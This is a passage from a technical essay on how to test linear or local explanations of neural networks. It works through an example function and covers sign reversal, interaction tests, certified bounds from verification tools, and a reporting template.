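The researcher picks a direction $d$, pushes along it by several multiples $s$ and computes

$$\text{error}(s) = \frac{|f(x_0 + sd) - f(x_0) - sJd|}{|sJd|}.$$

Adding 1 to $x_1$ raises the output by 0.5, exactly as predicted. The prediction is also exact for any other change in $x_1$ alone, because the function is linear in $x_1$ when $x_2$ stays fixed. Predictions for changes in $x_2$ are less accurate.

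| Change in $x_2$ | Predicted | Actual | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | +0.125 | +0.122 | 2% |
| +1 | +0.250 | +0.231 | 8% |
| +2 | +0.500 | +0.381 | 24% |
| +4 | +1.000 | +0.482 | 52% |

The error reaches 10% at a change of 1.17, so the explanation fails over the stated range of 2. Doubling the change from 2 to 4 increases the effect by only 27%.

If the explanation fails for large changes, its stated range is too wide. If the error stays large however small the change, the map is probably not the network's Jacobian, because of a programming mistake or because something in the map is frozen. The sizes tested should be closely spaced, since a response that stays flat and then jumps can look harmless on both sides of the jump.

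*A direction can be interpretable, causal, and predictive* ran this kind of test on eight language models, and its steering radius can suggest which sizes to try first. When there are too many components to test, the reliability score can help choose among them. Zhang and Wang corrected only the components that scored at least 0.1 and kept 97% of the improvement using 28% of the computation.

### Reverse its sign

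If the response is linear, opposite changes have equal and opposite effects. With $\Delta(d)$ for the actual change in output, a measure of the asymmetry is

$$\frac{|\Delta(d) + \Delta(-d)|}{|\Delta(d)| + |\Delta(-d)|}.$$

The score is 0 when the two changes have equal and opposite effects on the output, and 1 when both move the output the same way. Adding 2 to $x_2$ changes the output by +0.381 and subtracting 2 changes it by −0.381, so the example passes with a score of 0.

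The explanation passes the sign-reversal test even though both predictions are 24% off. This happens because the sigmoid flattens equally on either side of zero, and reversing the sign can't detect an error that is the same in both directions. At the point (1, 4), where the gate is nearly open, the explanation clearly fails the same test. Adding 2 to $x_2$ raises the output by 0.016, while subtracting 2 lowers it by 0.101, which gives a score of 0.73.

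If reversing a push does not reverse its effect, curvature matters at that push size, often because the operating point is close to saturation on one side. The researcher should then state the range over which the explanation holds separately for each direction. This matters most for steering, where people may assume that subtracting a direction has the opposite effect of adding it. *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models* included reversed pushes in its measurements, and control engineers routinely make the same comparison in step tests.

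### Combine changes

People often read a linear explanation as a list of contributions that add up. To test this, the researcher makes two changes separately and then together, and computes the interaction:

$$I = \Delta(d_1 + d_2) - \Delta(d_1) - \Delta(d_2).$$

Adding 1 to $x_1$ raises the output by 0.5, and adding 2 to $x_2$ raises it by 0.381, for a sum of 0.881. Making both changes raises it by 1.262, so the interaction is 0.381. This extra effect arises because raising $x_2$ opens the gate wider, which lets through more of the increase in $x_1$.

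The linear prediction for both changes is 1.0, which is only 0.262 too low because the gradient overstates the effect of $x_2$ by 0.119, and this cancels part of the interaction. Someone who compared only the total with the prediction would underestimate the interaction.

If a pair of components fails the test, a list of their separate contributions is incomplete, and the researcher should report their joint effect. Testing every pair takes a lot of computation. The 1,024 attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B form 523,776 pairs, and Zhang and Wang note that even estimating the interactions from second derivatives requires calculations that grow with the square of the number of components. They leave the interactions out because circuit-search tools rank components one at a time.

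Patching random groups takes less compute. Kramár and colleagues already do this in their check for missed components, but they assume that effects roughly add up. Comparing each group's effect with the sum of its members' separate effects would test that assumption.

### Release whatever was frozen

Frozen maps need an extra test. The researcher makes the same change twice in the real network, once with the gates, attention weights and normalisation factors held at their original values and once with them recomputed. The difference between the two effects shows what the frozen map leaves out.

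In the example, freezing the gate at 0.5 gives the map (0.5, 0), which reproduces the output exactly. Adding 1 to $x_1$ has the same effect whether or not the gate is frozen. Adding 2 to $x_2$ raises the output by 0.381 when the gate is free to change, but has no effect when it is frozen.

Releasing the frozen parts one group at a time, such as the attention weights and then the normalisation factors, shows which group matters. A map that fails can still describe how information flows at the current gate and attention values, but it shouldn't be used to predict the effects of interventions that change those values. Kamath and colleagues came close to this test when they repeated the Aunt Sally intervention with the remaining attention heads frozen.

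### Use other operating points

A researcher can test whether a map holds for other inputs by applying it, unchanged, at points not used to construct it. If it fails at a new point, comparing its prediction with that of a Jacobian computed there helps explain why. If only the old map fails, the network's local behaviour has changed. If both fail, the step from the new point is too large for any tangent approximation there.

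At (1, 4), the slope in $x_2$ is 0.018, down from 0.25. Adding 0.1 to $x_2$ there raises the output by 0.0017. The Jacobian computed there predicts 0.0018, while the old map predicts 0.025, about 15 times the true effect. At (−1, 0), the slope in $x_2$ is −0.25, so the old map gets the direction wrong. Varying only $x_2$ would not have revealed this reversal, so the test points should vary in all the ways that the inputs people will apply the explanation to do.

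Skifstad, Yang and Chou ran a test of this kind for a controller rather than an explanation. They measured linearisation errors on prompts unlike their reference.

If an explanation combines several local maps, the researcher also has to test it between their operating points. Suppose one map comes from $x_2 = 0$, another from $x_2 = 4$, and a schedule blends them equally at $x_2 = 2$. With $x_1$ at 1, the blended slope in $x_2$ is 0.134 and the true slope is 0.105, an error of 27%. With $x_1$ at −1, the true slope is −0.105, but a schedule that depends only on $x_2$ still gives 0.134.

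If the blended model is wrong midway between two operating points, it needs another operating point. If it predicts the wrong sign, the schedule needs another variable. The blended model should also be tested while its schedule updates, because changes in the schedule can introduce errors that no single map contains.

### Sampled tests and certified bounds

All these tests cover a finite number of changes, so they may miss the one that produces the largest error. In the example, the largest error found so far within the stated range is 0.262, from raising both inputs. But if $x_1$ falls by 1 while $x_2$ rises by 2, the explanation predicts no change, and the output falls by 0.5. This is the largest error in the range, and a researcher who tried only increases would have missed it.

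A certified bound covers every change in a region, including those nobody has tried. The usual way to get one is linear relaxation. As *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) explains, a program can enclose a nonlinear function between limits by taking a straight line and adding an interval wide enough to hold the error. For $x_2$ between −2 and 2,

$$\sigma(x_2) = 0.5 + 0.25x_2 + e, \qquad |e| \le 0.119.$$

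Multiplying by $x_1 = 1 + d_1$ and subtracting the linear prediction leaves the remainder

$$r = 0.25\,d_1d_2 + (1 + d_1)\,e.$$

The first term is at most 0.5 in size and the second at most 0.238, so the error cannot exceed 0.738. This bound is correct but almost 50% larger than the true maximum of 0.5, because the two terms never reach their limits together with the same sign. Splitting the region into quarters at the operating point and bounding each one separately lowers the bound to 0.62. Further splitting brings it closer to 0.5, but each split adds computation.

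The CROWN family of methods applies this idea to whole networks. It places one line above and one below each nonlinear function, over the range of the function's possible inputs. It then combines these lines through the layers to bound the network's output between two linear functions of its input. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, also adjusts the slopes of the lines and splits the region where the bounds are too loose.

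These lines need not be tangents. Between −2 and 2, a line with a slope of 0.19 stays within 0.041 of the sigmoid, which is about a third of the tangent's largest error. A verifier can use whichever line gives the tightest bound, but a test of an explanation has to use the explanation's own slope.

One set of problems in the competition involves certifying local linear models directly. Its proposers took a network from earlier work that steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images, and approximated it with a set of linear models, each with its own region and error margin. They added connections that pass the input straight to the output, so that a program could compare the network with the linear prediction. Programs proved 59 of the 60 claims about these models and refuted the other. This is the closest published precedent for testing between scheduled points, since each proof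 covers a whole region and not just its centre.

SobolBox, a program that estimates the range of a network's outputs from samples, agreed with the proofs on all of those 60 claims. But on a set of image generators, the judges penalised it for two answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample.

In another set of problems, the designers hid counterexamples from the usual search, which follows gradients towards a violation. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 45 of these 60 claims, while a simple program that relied on the usual search found none. An explanation can therefore pass a thorough search and still be wrong somewhere in its stated range.

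Certificates can be hard to obtain. Verification is NP-hard, and the computing time of every known exact method can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Programs that handle large networks therefore use bounds that are valid but sometimes too loose to settle the question, so a failed proof doesn't show that the claim is false. The programs can also contain mistakes. Eight of the 13 in the competition gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample.

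### How large a network can verification handle?

The largest network in the 2026 competition was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The α,β-CROWN program proved all 18 claims about it, each of which was that a certain change to a photograph could not alter the classification. The changes ranged from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. We can learn little about explanations from these proofs, because a classification can stay the same while the gradient changes completely. The programs did certify linear models of the taxiway network, but that network has 203,000 parameters and only four inputs.

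Transformers are harder to verify. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) describes this work as still at a very early stage. One set of problems in the competition uses two small image transformers with at most 76,000 parameters each, whose designers replaced the usual normalisation with a simpler kind. Every pixel could change by up to one grey level out of 255. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 claims within a limit of 100 seconds per image.

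A program called ACT reported proofs for all 200, but a false proof would probably go unnoticed because the designers had removed nearly every image with a known counterexample. The judges also penalised ACT for ten answers on other problems.

In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) identify the memory of a single graphics processor as the practical limit on verification, and they split the calculation across several processors. More memory would help with larger networks but not with the number of possible prompts. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a program that sees only a model's inputs and outputs may have to try every input before it can guarantee anything. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 125 trillion possible three-token prompts.

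The work closest to this section's subject is *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), by Zhang, Huang and colleagues. They take an observation about a language model's attention, such as which token a head attends to most, and try to prove that it holds for every small change to the token vectors. In the first layer of GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), they proved this in 70% of cases. A search for counterexamples had shown that it could be true in at most 73%, so the method proved almost all of the true cases.

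Certification became harder in deeper layers and larger models. In the second layer, it succeeded in 48% of cases, against an upper limit of 78%. In GPT-2 medium, with the allowed change halved, it succeeded in 41% of cases, against an upper limit of 91%, and each case took about 45 minutes.

The method is also less rigorous after the first layer, where it uses a Jacobian plus an allowance for the remainder. In practice, the researchers estimate this allowance from samples and multiply it by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. A search through 450 cases found no counterexample, but the results for deeper layers are strong tests rather than strict proofs.

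The certified regions are also tiny. The typical allowed change was 3–7% of the distance to the nearest other token, so replacing even one word is a change at least 14 times too large. Limiting changes to a few meaningful directions allows larger regions. In the first layer of BERT-tiny, a very small model, the researchers certified some attention properties over all mixtures of five paraphrases, a region up to 3,500 times as wide.

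Testing even a small region around an input can reveal differences that testing the input alone would miss. Earlier researchers had assigned two attention heads in GPT-2's first layer the same role of finding repeated names. When Zhang, Huang and colleagues allowed every component of the token vectors to change by up to 0.0005, they could certify one head's main target on all 60 prompts but the other's on only one.

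### Changes the network never meets

A test may push an activation to a value that no prompt would produce. If the explanation fails there, the failure is real but irrelevant to the model's ordinary behaviour. In the example, the worst error of 0.5 occurs only when $x_1$ falls to 0. If $x_1$ never falls below 1 in practice, the worst error is about 0.27.

Copying activations from real prompts helps but doesn't remove the problem, because a copied activation may never naturally occur in combination with the rest of the network's state. Points between two real activations may be just as artificial.

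The kind of change used in a test affects the result. Zhang and Wang tested their second-order correction by setting activations to zero or replacing them with activations from unrelated prompts or random tokens. In GPT-2, the correction removed roughly 78–90% of the gradient's error in each case, but only 54% when they replaced a name or place with another plausible one. Testing only artificial changes would have overstated how well the correction works on realistic ones.

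The right changes to test depend on what the explanation is for. Steering creates unusual activations, so an explanation of steering should pass at those activations. An explanation of ordinary behaviour should pass on changes between real prompts, and failures elsewhere matter less. Reporting the distance from each altered activation to the nearest real one, along with the usual distance between real activations, would let readers judge how unusual the altered activations are.

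### Results that depend on the output

An explanation can pass a test for one output and fail it for another. Suppose $y$ in the example is the difference between two tokens' logits, so that the first token's probability is $\sigma(y)$. Adding 4 to $x_1$ raises $y$ by exactly the predicted 2. But the probability rises by only 0.30, compared with the 0.47 predicted from its gradient.

The researcher should test the output that the explanation is about, since no single output is correct in general. Logits are often closer to linear, but people usually care about what the model writes, which depends on probabilities. Scores from an AI judge also depend on the choice of judge, as the steering-radius study found. If the conclusion is meant to be broader, the researcher should also test a second output.

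### Correct predictions from the wrong mechanism

The most serious objection is that an explanation could pass every test and still misdescribe how the network works. For any inputs,

$$x_1\,\sigma(x_2) = x_1 - x_1\,\sigma(-x_2).$$

One network might compute the left side by letting part of $x_1$ through a gate, while another might compute the right side by passing on all of $x_1$ and subtracting the unwanted part. Their outputs and gradients are identical everywhere, so no test that changes only the inputs can distinguish them.

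An intervention inside the network can distinguish the two networks. At (1, 0), setting the sigmoid's output to zero gives 0 in the first network and 1 in the second. A claim about mechanism therefore needs tests on the internal parts it names, with a prediction for each.

Zhang and Wang acknowledge that accurate estimates for single components don't show whether a circuit is complete (contains everything that matters) or minimal (contains nothing unnecessary). A researcher who has tested only inputs and outputs should claim only that the explanation predicts the response, not that it describes the mechanism.

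### A reporting template

A short table published with each explanation would show readers what the explanation covers. The right-hand column fills in the template for the worked example, using a narrower range than the one that failed.

| Entry | Worked example |
|---|---|
| Output | $y = x_1\sigma(x_2)$ |
| Operating point | (1, 0) |
| Map, and anything frozen | Gradient (0.5, 0.25), nothing frozen |
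| Tolerance | 10% of the predicted change, or 0.02 if larger |
| Range for single changes | $x_1$: any size; $x_2$: up to 1.17 either way |
| Range for combined changes | Up to 0.1 in $x_1$ and 0.6 in $x_2$ |
| Type of evidence | Proof, with a largest error of 0.019 for combined changes |
| Other operating points | Fails at (1, 4) and (−1, 0) |
| Claims about mechanism | None tested |

The range for combined changes is much smaller because the inputs interact and their predicted effects can cancel while the errors do not. For a language model, a list of the changes tried, with the number of runs and the largest error found, would usually replace the proof.
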